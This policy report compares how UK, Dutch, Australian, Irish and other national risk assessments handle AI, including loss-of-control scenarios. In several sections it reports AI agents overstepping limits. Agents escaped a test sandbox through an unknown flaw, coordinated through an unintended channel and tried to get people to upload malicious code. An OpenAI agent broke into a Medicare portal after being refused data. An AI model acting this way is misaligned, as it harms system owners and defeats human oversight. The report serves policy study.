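Three days later, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, gave the government's fullest public account of AI agents acting beyond their instructions. It covered incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through an unintended channel. Some had tried to get people to act for them, for instance by uploading malicious code to the internet.

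Narayan also offered some reassurance. He said that all the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that some of the agents had been told they were in a simulation. Existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, he said, but he also said that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cyber security standards. Both claims can be true if the precautions that failed were those of the people running the agents. That would be awkward for planners, because the government's usual advice on cyber attacks is about the potential victim's defences.

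Most of these cases would count as misalignment in the narrow sense, since people were able to stop the agents. Narayan treated them as a warning of something worse. He wrote that there could be a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI's capabilities advance faster than the techniques for controlling it. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents with AI agents. He did not say how much each would get, and he did not mention the National Risk Register or the AI Risk Register.

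In October the government itself used the term in a Cabinet Office press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which refers to "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This is close to a definition, which DSIT had not supplied in March. It is broad, since it would include a system that evaded oversight for an hour and was then easy to switch off. The government said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to address this and other risks.

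The press release also contains an argument for treating incidents with AI agents as emergencies. According to the Cabinet Office, a major one could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle, and responding to it would take new expertise. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working on how to respond. The government also planned to look at how companies could report near misses. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the pledges went far enough. Much of the wording is tentative, with ministers promising to "explore" and "look at" measures whose details they had yet to settle.

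### The prime minister's warning

On 30 November 2026 Burnham went further, telling the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other parliamentary committees, about a letter he had received from AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports the passages he read out, in which AISI believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another part of the letter, in which AISI found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

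AISI's wording is clearer than the similar warning in the *Chronic risks analysis* because it refers directly to oversight and control. The institute was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, and said that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. The passages that Burnham read out included no probability estimates.

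Burnham's response was mostly political and international. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an agreement on AI safety when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants countries to accept that people must always keep control of AI systems, that developers must report incidents quickly and that independent experts must be able to check their work.

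He also told the committee that a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had probably involved AI tools. The government had taken services offline as a precaution. If people directed the attack, it was misuse, which the National Risk Register covers in its cyber entries.

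## How do the Dutch national assessments treat AI?

The Netherlands treats AI mostly as an amplifier of other threats. Its national risk assessment has more than sixty scenarios, none with AI in the title, and lists AI-based cyber attacks among the threats that may matter in ten to twenty years. The fullest official treatment is a separate study from December 2024, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, by the two Dutch intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism (NCTV). They considered whether AI could take control over people and thought the chance that this would ever affect national security was very small, but did not rule it out.

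The risk assessment itself is Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), the "government-wide risk analysis of national security". It seems to be the latest edition. In June 2026, the Dutch cabinet's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026), a strategy for international security, confirmed that the 2022 analysis and the national security strategy built on it remain the framework for the whole government. The national security strategy runs until 2029. The experts who scored the scenarios met in January and February 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Dutch ministers are still using an assessment that predates most of what people now call advanced AI.

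### A network of analysts

The Analistennetwerk (analysts' network) has assessed threats to the Netherlands since 2011. Seven organisations form its core: the public health institute RIVM, the applied research organisation TNO, the Clingendael institute for international relations, the economic research bureau SEO, the research centre WODC, and the civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD. Companies, research institutes and regional safety authorities also contribute. The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissioned the 2022 analysis.

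In the Netherlands, subject experts score the risks, whereas UK departments score their own. An AI scenario would therefore not need a department willing to own it, but someone in the network would still have to propose it.

The analysts do not rank the threats. They note that the "biggest" risk could be the most likely, the most damaging or one fairly high on both counts, and they leave that choice to the government's security strategy.

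### From theme to score

The 2022 analysis covers deliberate and accidental threats from inside and outside the country, so its remit does not exclude harm that an AI system causes by itself. It sorts threats into nine themes: climate and natural disasters, infectious diseases, major accidents, extremism and terrorism (together with polarisation), interference in the democratic state, international and military threats, economic threats, cyber threats, and threats to vital infrastructure. As in the UK, no theme clearly covers harm that starts with an AI system. Even the major accidents theme covers only radiation, chemicals and transport.

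Each theme has several categories, and most categories have one or more scenarios. Under natural disasters, for example, the flooding category has one scenario for a flood from the sea and another for a river flood. The scenarios cover about the next five years, for both malicious and non-malicious threats. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid stresses that a scenario only illustrates its category and that the set is not exhaustive. A missing scenario is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it would be in a register meant to be exhaustive.

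Experts then judge how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do to six national security interests. Each interest has its own criteria, which AIVD, MIVD and NCTV list in an annex to their study:

- territorial security: the integrity of the country's territory, its international position, digital space and allied territory
- physical security: deaths, serious injuries and chronic illness, and a lack of basic necessities
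- economic security: costs and damage to the vitality of the economy
- ecological security: lasting damage to nature and the environment
- social and political stability: disruption of daily life, damage to democracy and the rule of law, and wider effects on society
- international order and stability: damage to state sovereignty, human rights treaties, the rules of international finance and trade, or multilateral institutions, and instability in nearby states

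The Dutch criterion for digital space, meaning computer networks and information systems, has no direct equivalent among the UK's seven dimensions of impact. Dutch experts can use it to record serious damage to computer systems even when nobody dies and the power stays on.

The analysts calculate a total impact from the scores on the six interests and place it in one of five classes: limited, considerable, serious, very serious or catastrophic. (One sentence in the report mentions six classes, but the summary and the diagram have five.) Likelihood also has five classes: very unlikely, unlikely, somewhat likely, likely and very likely. The result is a five-by-five diagram much like the UK's. Only two scenarios are classed as catastrophic: a flood from the sea, which is unlikely, and a pandemic like COVID-19, which is somewhat likely.

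One scenario, an attack on a cloud service provider (a company that stores data and runs software for others), shows how the method handles a digital threat. The experts rated it likely and very serious, the second-highest class on both scales. It is one of nine scenarios the analysts single out for combining high likelihood with high impact. Yet the experts expected few noticeable effects apart from the damage to digital space, which got the maximum score, and they admitted that they could not tell which vital services the attack would disrupt.

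This rating suggests that a threat in the Dutch system can score highly overall because of a single extreme effect. The UK documents do not make clear whether the same is true of the UK method.

The other digital scenarios score lower, at least on impact:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a cloud service provider | likely | very serious |
| Ransomware attack on a telecom company | very unlikely | serious |
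| Collateral damage from a cyber attack | very likely | considerable |
| Misconfiguration at a large internet service provider | likely | considerable |
| Cyber espionage against the government | likely | considerable |
| Attack on industrial control systems in the chemical sector | unlikely | considerable |
| Ransomware attack on health care | unlikely | considerable |

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid gives several reasons for the modest impact scores. Providers have a commercial interest in fixing problems quickly, customers can often switch to backup systems, and the internet's decentralised design tends to confine a disruption to particular users or services. The analysts add that the consequences of digital failures are very hard to predict, which may have affected the scores. These reasons are sensible for ransomware and faulty settings, but they all depend on operators being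 able to repair a system once they know what is wrong, which they could not do if people lost control of an AI system.

### Where AI appears in the 2022 analysis

The analysts mention AI by name only twice in the chapters on threats. In the chapter on cyber threats, they list advanced AI-based attacks beside quantum computers, which could break today's encryption. In a passage on the energy transition, they write that AI may help balance supply and demand on the electricity grid, so someone needs to watch for weaknesses that a cyber attack could exploit.

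Deepfakes, which are fake images, video or audio made with AI, also appear twice. One appearance is in a scored scenario in which Russia stirs up Dutch arguments about refugees and COVID-19, partly with deepfakes, while putting military pressure on NATO. The experts rated this campaign very likely and its impact serious, and the scenario is one of nine that the analysts single out. The cause is a foreign government and deepfakes are one of its tools, so in the terms this report uses for every country, the scenario is misuse, with AI as an amplifier.

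The second reference to deepfakes comes in a discussion of tensions in society, where the analysts predicted that people without technical knowledge would soon be able to make convincing ones. They were right, since by the end of 2024, according to AIVD, MIVD and NCTV, anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds or minutes of audio.

Autonomous systems get even less attention. The closest passage is in the chapter on international and military threats, where the analysts warn that new weapons technology shortens reaction times and makes events less predictable. They do not name the technology, and the description would fit both autonomous weapons and very fast missiles.

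None of the scenarios has AI as its evident cause, but some would still be useful in an AI incident. The analysts note, for instance, that a power cut has largely the same impact whatever causes it. The UK plans around common consequences for the same reason.

### Dormant threats and wild cards

The nearest Dutch counterpart to the UK's chronic risks is the "dormant threat" (*sluimerende dreiging*), a development that may become relevant to national security in ten to twenty years but might already require action. The analysts describe these threats but do not score them. Examples include antibiotic resistance, shortages of technical staff, climate change and AI-based cyber attacks.

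The Dutch separate scenarios from dormant threats mainly by how far away they are, whereas the UK separates acute from chronic risks mainly by the kind of response they need. But the Dutch analysts also call foreign influence campaigns dormant, even though these are under way, because they consist of many small and often legal acts that do little damage separately. A country may notice too late that it has become dependent on another state. The same reasoning would apply to a gradual loss of control over AI, in which people hand over one decision after another, but the analysts do not extend it to AI.

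The UK and Dutch governments differ mainly in how much they have published about AI. The UK's analysis of chronic risks has four pages on AI, whereas the main Dutch report covers AI as a dormant threat in part of one sentence.

The time horizon of ten to twenty years also proved too long. Counted from 2022, it ran from 2032 to 2042, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Very few people in early 2022 would have predicted this, and five years was a reasonable horizon for planning. But dormant threats have no score that analysts must update, so nothing in the method makes them notice when one becomes active.

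The 2022 edition also introduced "wild cards", which explore the limits of what is imaginable. These have no scores either, and the main report refers readers to the nine theme reports for them. Loss of control would fit well as a wild card, so the analysts may have discussed it in a theme report even though the main report does not mention it.

A low probability alone would not keep an AI scenario off the Dutch diagram. All four major accident scenarios, including one at the Borssele nuclear power station, are in the lowest likelihood class. The analysts included them to find out whether such accidents could affect national security or would only have local effects. They could include a scenario about an AI system outside human control for the same reason, if the experts could describe one concretely enough to score and thought it possible within five years.

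### The 2024 trend analysis

Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) examines what had changed in the two years since the risk analysis. It was meant to help the government update how it carries out its security strategy, and consists of a main report and a more detailed second volume. VRBN's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid juli 2024* (2024), a short summary by a regional safety authority, reports that most threats had increased.

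AI became more prominent in this exercise. The detailed volume surveys technologies with possible implications for national security, including robotics and autonomous systems, which have their own sections. AI also has its own section, though it is only about a page long. The survey is separate from the list of threats, so by 2024 the network considered AI important enough to monitor but had not made it a threat theme.

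AI also appears under infectious diseases. Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid says that AI might help laboratories analyse the DNA of possible pathogens very quickly or check waste water for them. It says AI might also make information about harmful agents easier for malicious people to find, though they would still need money, equipment and materials. It concludes that technology could increase or reduce the danger, and that the overall threat has not changed significantly since 2022.

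This treatment is more balanced and useful than a bare warning about AI-designed viruses because it identifies the obstacles an attacker would still face. It again concerns misuse. The only accident mentioned nearby is a conventional laboratory release. Accidental and deliberate releases have both become more likely because more laboratories around the world have been working on dangerous pathogens since COVID-19.

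### The intelligence services on AI

The December 2024 study is the first of these Dutch documents to be entirely about AI. The AIVD, MIVD and NCTV wrote it, and they are well placed to influence the next risk analysis because the AIVD and MIVD belong to the analysts' network and the NCTV commissions the network's work. The study uses the network's framework to discuss the six security interests in turn, but it does not score anything and explicitly says that it does not establish how large a threat AI is.

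The main finding of the Dutch national assessments is that AI very likely strengthens various existing threats. The introduction makes a broader but less confident claim, that AI will probably strengthen nearly all of them.

The findings vary a good deal between the six interests:

- **Territory and digital space.** States are building AI into weapons and military planning, and hackers use language models to write convincing phishing emails and malicious software. The services say that AI already strengthens these threats, although its influence on actual cyber attacks is not clearly visible.
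- **Physical safety.** AI was not yet a substantial threat. The services could imagine terrorists obtaining military AI, saboteurs tricking self-driving cars, or someone using AI to develop a chemical or biological weapon. They cited tests by the research organisation RAND, which found that the language models of the time could not provide the means to make a biological weapon.
- **The economy.** The Netherlands may come to depend on a few American and Chinese companies for its AI. In the most extreme case, a foreign government could use AI products in vital infrastructure to sabotage it.
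- **Nature and the environment.** The services knew of no one using AI to damage the environment deliberately. Data centres use a lot of electricity and cooling water, but the effects are hard to quantify because companies are reluctant to share their figures.
- **Society and politics.** AI makes disinformation and extremist propaganda cheaper. In July 2024 Dutch agencies helped to disrupt a Russian campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on the social network X. The services doubted that more AI propaganda would actually lead more people to violence.
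- **International order.** The United States and China are competing for leadership in AI, and each wants to set the standards that other countries follow.

The reservations in this list make the study more credible. The services separated the spread of propaganda, which had probably increased, from radicalisation, where they lacked evidence, rather than simply saying that AI makes terrorism worse.

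The study starts from the premise that AI itself is not a threat and that the danger lies in how people apply it and what they intend. This works well for hackers and spies but less well for harm that nobody intends. The services seem to have recognised this, because their conclusion adds that careless development or use of AI could also affect national security, with consequences ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital services. They also call it a serious and possibly dangerous shortcoming that developers understand so little of the inner workings of large models.

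Among AI emergencies, the existing Dutch scenarios would best suit the failure of a vital service caused by a malfunction in its AI system, since the scenarios for power cuts and internet failures already cover much of the damage. Such a failure is neither misuse nor loss of control. An operator could presumably switch the system off, and the damage would come from having relied on it.

### AI that gains control over people

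The services discuss loss of control in one paragraph near the end. They say that autonomous AI that could gain control over people is not currently a threat to national security. They note that some experts fear this could happen if people hand over too many important decisions or if the systems try to extend their own influence. The UK's discussion paper of October 2023 describes the same two routes.

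The services then discussed what would make AI hard to control, mentioning systems that could survive without human help and could copy and modify themselves. They wrote that no existing system could do this, but they did not entirely rule out the possibility, and they noted that recent research had shown advanced models performing some of the relevant tasks. They called the idea controversial and the chance of any effect on national security *zeer gering* (very small). They expected people with bad intentions to matter far more in the coming years.

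This counts as considering AI outside human control by the standard set at the start. By the end of 2024, the Dutch government had published an official judgement of its likelihood, which is more than the UK has done with the scenarios in its AI Risk Register. The judgement is brief, however. The services give no percentage and do not use the network's likelihood classes, so "very small" cannot be placed on the Dutch diagram. They also assess only the likelihood, not how bad the result would be. The network assessed both for a flood from the sea, which is among its most prominent risks even though it is unlikely.

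The wording is narrow too. The services judged the chance that AI gains control *over people*, but an AI system can escape human control without controlling anyone, for example if nobody can shut it down. The passage on self-copying systems shows that the services had thought about such an escape, but it is not clear that their low estimate covers it.

The introduction takes a firmer tone, warning against extreme images and saying AI will "certainly" not mean the end of humanity. This does not strictly contradict the later paragraph, because a loss of control could be serious without killing everyone. But it is odd to claim certainty about a technology whose effects on society the same study calls partly unpredictable.

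The evidence has also changed since then. The statement that no AI system could survive and copy itself was about 2024 models. The attack on Hugging Face still falls short of what the services described, since the agents did not gain control over anyone and could still be shut down. But it weakens the services' assumption that harm from AI will come mainly from people who deliberately misuse it. The study also reported experts' fears that more advanced AI could one day carry out an entire cyber attack autonomously, which seems much less speculative in 2026.

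## How do Australia and New Zealand treat AI?

Australia does not appear to publish a national risk register. Its closest equivalent is a crisis management framework that lists 14 kinds of hazard and names a minister and an agency to lead the response to each. AI is not on the list. Officials would probably handle an AI emergency as a cyber incident or, failing that, as a "novel or ambiguous hazard", a category with no plan of its own. A minor incident tested these arrangements in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. New Zealand seems to publish a list of national risks but not the assessments behind it, and it is uncertain whether the list includes AI.

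### Fourteen hazards and no scores

The central document is the *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which does much the same job as the UK's Cabinet Office. For each hazard, the framework designates a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official, and it usually refers to a national plan. The hazards range from natural disasters and terrorism to space weather and accidents at offshore petroleum facilities. The latest edition appears to be version 4.1, from September 2025, which contains only minor administrative updates.

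The framework has no likelihood or impact scores, so a reader cannot tell whether the government worries more about a pandemic or a solar storm. The lack of scores also makes a new entry easier to add than in the UK or the Netherlands. To list AI, the government would need to choose a minister and an agency and, ideally, write a plan, but it would not have to estimate the probability of an AI disaster. PM&C reviews the framework every year and could add AI then, as it did with an annex on cyber incidents in September 2023.

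Other documents serve some of the purposes of a register. The National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) keeps guidance for departments that write crisis plans. The National Emergency Risk Assessment Guidelines give the states and territories, which respond first to most emergencies, a common method for assessing risks, but do not list the country's risks. The national assessment that the government released in September 2025 covered only climate risks.

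Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, told the government that Australia lacks systematic risk assessment and complained that disaster policy concentrates on common disasters, such as fires and floods. The charity campaigns on rarer catastrophes, so it has a stake in the argument, but the lack of a public register supports its view. The government may well hold classified assessments, since the framework makes it responsible for coordinating "threat and security risk assessments".

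Like the UK's register, the framework focuses on emergencies. It covers preparation for an imminent crisis, response, relief and early recovery, but not prevention or longer-term risk reduction. It also excludes crises that governments manage mainly through policy, such as financial crises. It would therefore exclude a gradual loss of jobs to AI, as would the UK's list of acute risks.

An AI emergency could count as a crisis, because the definition includes events that are "natural, human-induced or technology-caused". This could cover harm that starts with an AI system itself, which does not clearly fit any of the UK or Dutch themes. The event must also require an immediate government response outside normal arrangements, a condition that mattered in the Medicare case.

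### Who would lead in an AI emergency?

How Australia and New Zealand treat AI depends on what the AI system does. The hazards and leaders in this table come from PM&C's online list, while the AI incidents are illustrations.

| AI incident | Closest listed hazard | Lead minister | Coordinating agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into government computers | Cyber incidents | Cyber security | Department of Home Affairs |
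| A faulty AI system causes a long power cut | Domestic energy supply crises | Energy | Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water |
| A pathogen designed with AI escapes from a laboratory | Domestic public health crises | Health and aged care | Department of Health and Aged Care |
| An AI system does harm that no existing plan covers | Novel or ambiguous hazard | Emergency management, by default | NEMA, by default |

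The cyber category is the broadest of these. PM&C defines a cyber incident as one or more "unwanted or unexpected" events that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a network, a system or the information in it. The definition does not require an attacker or intent to harm, so it covers an AI agent that breaks into a system without anyone telling it to.

If such an incident became a crisis, officials would use the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan*. According to The Strategist's *Preparing for cyberattacks is good; preventing them is better* (2025), the government released the plan in June 2025 and added a fourth tier of coordination, for a "nationally catastrophic incident". The plan includes arrangements for briefing ministers and the states and for telling the public what has happened and what they can do.

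Some AI incidents would not fit the cyber definition because they would leave the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. For example, a chatbot might help thousands of people make a dangerous substance while its servers ran normally and nobody stole any data.

The last row of the table is for cases like this. PM&C describes a novel or ambiguous hazard as one that nobody has anticipated and that existing plans cannot deal with. The minister for emergency management and NEMA take charge until the government agrees on someone more suitable. This is a sensible precaution, and the UK's register has no obvious equivalent. Strictly, the definition no longer fits AI, because the government has anticipated AI incidents even if it has not written a plan for them. In practice, officials would probably use the category anyway.

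When no listed hazard clearly applies to an incident, Australia's PM&C works with NEMA and other agencies to find a coordinating agency, based mainly on where the consequences fall. They would have to make this choice while the incident was under way, which would be difficult if an AI system disrupted banks one day and hospitals the next.

### Proposals to list AI

In February 2026, The Strategist, the website of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, published a proposal to make AI incidents an explicit category in the framework, with a dedicated crisis plan. Its main argument was that AI incidents do not fit neatly into any listed hazard, including cyber incidents. It cited China as a model because Chinese national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response process.

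A separate category would mean that someone already had the job when an incident began, but many AI incidents would then belong to two categories. If an AI system shut down part of the electricity grid, the energy minister and the AI lead might both have a claim to take charge. A new category would need a rule for such cases, perhaps one that leaves the energy department in charge of restoring power and makes the AI lead responsible for stopping the system.

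The government had partly anticipated the proposal. According to The Strategist, the government's National AI Plan says officials are preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and evaluating how AI harms fit within the crisis framework. This is more specific than anything the UK has published about its own register, but Australia does not seem to have announced the result of the evaluation.

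Good Ancestors has mostly argued for changes to other instruments. Its *Horizon 2* (2025) asks the government to address AI risks in the next stage of its cyber security strategy. The charity's *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence* argues that the rules for the risk management programmes that critical infrastructure operators must have should anticipate the growing role of AI and the new national security threats that come with it.

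Good Ancestors' most useful proposal for loss of control is about data centres. The charity's *AI Infrastructure Under the SOCI Act* describes a scenario in which someone runs a malicious program in a data centre whose operator has little idea which customer is responsible. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (the SOCI Act), the government can order some facilities to isolate or terminate such a program. But the charity says the act covers data centres only if they wholly or mainly serve the government or other critical infrastructure. A data centre that rents computers to AI companies might not qualify, in which case the government could not use this power there.

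The scenario is about misuse, but the same gap would matter if an AI agent copied itself to a commercial data centre. Even if a crisis plan named the right minister, that minister might lack the legal power to have the agent switched off. In its April 2026 submission, *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers*, the charity Good Ancestors supported a government plan to strengthen ministers' powers under the act and asked for more transparency and incident reporting on AI.

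The government does not seem to have replied to these submissions directly, and its 2026 advice to its own departments was more conventional. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Department of Home Affairs warned that AI was shortening attacks from days to hours. It told agencies to fix long-neglected basic security and said they did not need the most advanced AI models to defend themselves. British ministers and officials gave businesses similar advice in July. Both governments' advice treats AI as an amplifier of cyber attacks.

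### The Medicare portal

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the Medicare incident to 18 June 2026, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had given an internal agent a question about medical spending. The agent went to a Medicare portal that publishes statistics for researchers. When the portal refused it some of the information, the agent gained access without authorisation. OpenAI said that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

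This was misalignment, since the agent did something OpenAI did not intend. It does not count as loss of control, because nobody tried and failed to stop the agent. But nobody was watching it closely enough to try, and OpenAI recorded the incident only after reviewing billions of training and testing runs.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

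- **12 August:** by this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's cyber security staff found the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirmed the problem, rated its impact "low", told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
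- **17 September:** the agency briefed the advisers of Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services.
- **19 September:** Gallagher's team informed the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute also heard about it that day.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

The agent's actions met the crisis framework's definition of a cyber incident because they affected the confidentiality of information on a government system. Under the framework, the lead minister would have been Tony Burke, who is responsible for both cyber security and home affairs, and the lead official the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Both learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

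The main reason is probably that officials never regarded the incident as a crisis. Information Age's account of the days up to 19 September does not mention anyone activating the framework or the cyber plan. Services Australia checked the report, closed the portal and looked for further damage, all of which a cyber security team can do as part of its normal work. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later called the impact "relatively minor". An incident that exposed statistics and file names should probably fall below the threshold for a crisis.

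There is also a case for a higher rating. PM&C lists public trust in government institutions among the things a crisis may affect, and community expectations of national leadership among the reasons to activate the framework. Albanese set up a taskforce within a week of hearing about the breach, which went beyond business as usual. The incident mattered because of what it suggested about AI agents, and a rating based on the damage to one portal could not reflect that.

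The cyber label also affected who heard about the incident. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had wanted to get the matter "nailed down from a cyber incident perspective", and he offered to contact the institute the following week. His priorities were reasonable, but the list of people to call did not include the institute, which was the body most likely to know whether other agents might behave the same way.

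OpenAI made a similar choice. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he admitted the company should have contacted ministers. OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident".

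According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. A better crisis plan would not have helped, because a government can't use one until it knows there is an incident. Most of the delay came before the government knew of the breach. OpenAI apparently did not notice it for almost eight weeks, then took about four more to report what it had documented.

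Better security might have prevented the breach. Kwon described it as "not super-sophisticated", and the government intends to retire the ageing portal. ANAO, the national audit office, had earlier found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were partly effective, and the agency had agreed to ten recommendations. The advice to get the basics right therefore applies to misaligned agents as well as criminals, at least when the agents are no more skilled than this one.

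The full extent of the agents' activity is less clear. Marles said in September that their dealings with three other government websites appeared to be entirely normal. The documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

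### What has changed since September

The Australian government ordered a rapid review on the day it disclosed the breach. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review assesses whether laws, governance and information-sharing are adequate for "a cyber incident involving AI". The document describes the cause as misaligned activity by an OpenAI model. The government has thus officially acknowledged that an AI system can cause an incident without a human attacker, although it still classes the result as a cyber incident. The review was also meant to inform separate work on crisis management arrangements, so the evaluation promised in the National AI Plan was probably unfinished.

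On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an article on a website that tracks AI incidents, quotes several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Another is about legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses.

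A third recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from engaging in harmful conduct. Such an offence would suit misalignment better than ordinary hacking laws, which generally require that a person intended to gain access. The Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and said it had received no formal report of a crime.

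CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia will make AI companies report immediately when their models "go rogue". Ministers have promised this duty, but it does not yet exist. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review recommendations Australia accepted create no new duty and set no start date. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and to create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would independently assess models.

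None of the recommendations quoted in these reports adds AI to the crisis framework, though the review may have addressed this elsewhere. For now, an AI emergency would fall to the minister for cyber security or, by default, to the minister for emergency management. It is unclear whether the new regulator would have a role during an emergency or only enforce the rules before and after one.

The most immediate change may be at OpenAI. Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during tests and will notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. That is a large improvement on 12 weeks, but neither OpenAI nor any other developer is obliged to report that quickly.

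Public warnings have continued to focus on human attackers. In late October the Australian Signals Directorate described AI as an "unprecedented" threat, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). The agency was referring to hackers, some working for foreign governments, who use AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an increase of 80%. These figures support continuing to treat AI as an amplifier, but the Medicare breach suggests that treating it only as an amplifier is not enough.

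### New Zealand

New Zealand is closer to the UK in that its government keeps a national risk register. But it has traditionally treated the register as classified, and it appears to publish only a list of nationally significant risks without the full assessments, so outsiders cannot see the worst-case scenarios or the scores.

It is uncertain whether AI is on New Zealand's list, so the current version is worth checking. The list would show only where New Zealand places AI. If AI has an entry, the title alone might not show whether officials had misuse or loss of control in mind. Officials could also have considered AI agents in a classified scenario under a heading such as cyber attacks, even if AI has no entry of its own.

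## How do other European countries and the EU treat AI?

Ireland includes AI in a national list of risks, but the list covers strategic problems and the government has not updated it since 2024. Switzerland published a new analysis in February 2026 with 44 emergency scenarios, none of them about AI. Finland, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Germany are harder to classify, and there is no sign that any of the seven countries has an emergency scenario for AI. The European Commission planned an EU-wide assessment of risks and threats for 2026 but does not seem to have published it.

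### Ireland's two assessments

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, and a reader who finds only one could easily misunderstand how the country treats AI. The OECD's *Country case study Ireland* describes both as central to how Ireland manages emerging risks.

Ireland's Department of the Taoiseach (prime minister) writes an overview of strategic risks. The first edition came out in 2014, and a new one usually followed each year after a public consultation. Its *National Risk Assessment 2023* (2024) covers 25 economic, geopolitical, social, environmental and technological risks "over the short, medium and long term".

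The Department of Defence manages the other assessment, which covers risks that could trigger a national emergency. According to RTÉ's *Here are the top 5 risks facing Ireland in the coming years*, officials complete it every three years and use reasonable worst-case scenarios, as the UK does. The scenario for supply chain disruption is a rapid escalation of a regional conflict.

| | Strategic overview | Emergency assessment |
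|---|---|---|
| Department | Taoiseach | Defence |
| Latest edition | 2024 | 2023, published in March 2024 |
| Number of risks | 24 | 22 |
| Usual interval | one year | three years |
| AI | has its own heading | not among the top-rated or new risks that the government announced |

The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) puts AI first among five technological risks, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies". The others are energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity and data, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As in the UK's *Chronic risks analysis*, AI has its own heading but apparently no worst-case scenario or place on a risk matrix.

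The Irish government's worries about AI in 2023 were mainly social. Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023) reports that officials thought AI might spread conspiracy theories, reshape jobs and create political instability. Spreading conspiracy theories is misuse, but job losses are neither misuse nor misalignment, because the AI systems would be doing what their owners wanted. None of these examples involves AI outside human control, and it is uncertain whether the 2024 National Risk Assessment goes further.

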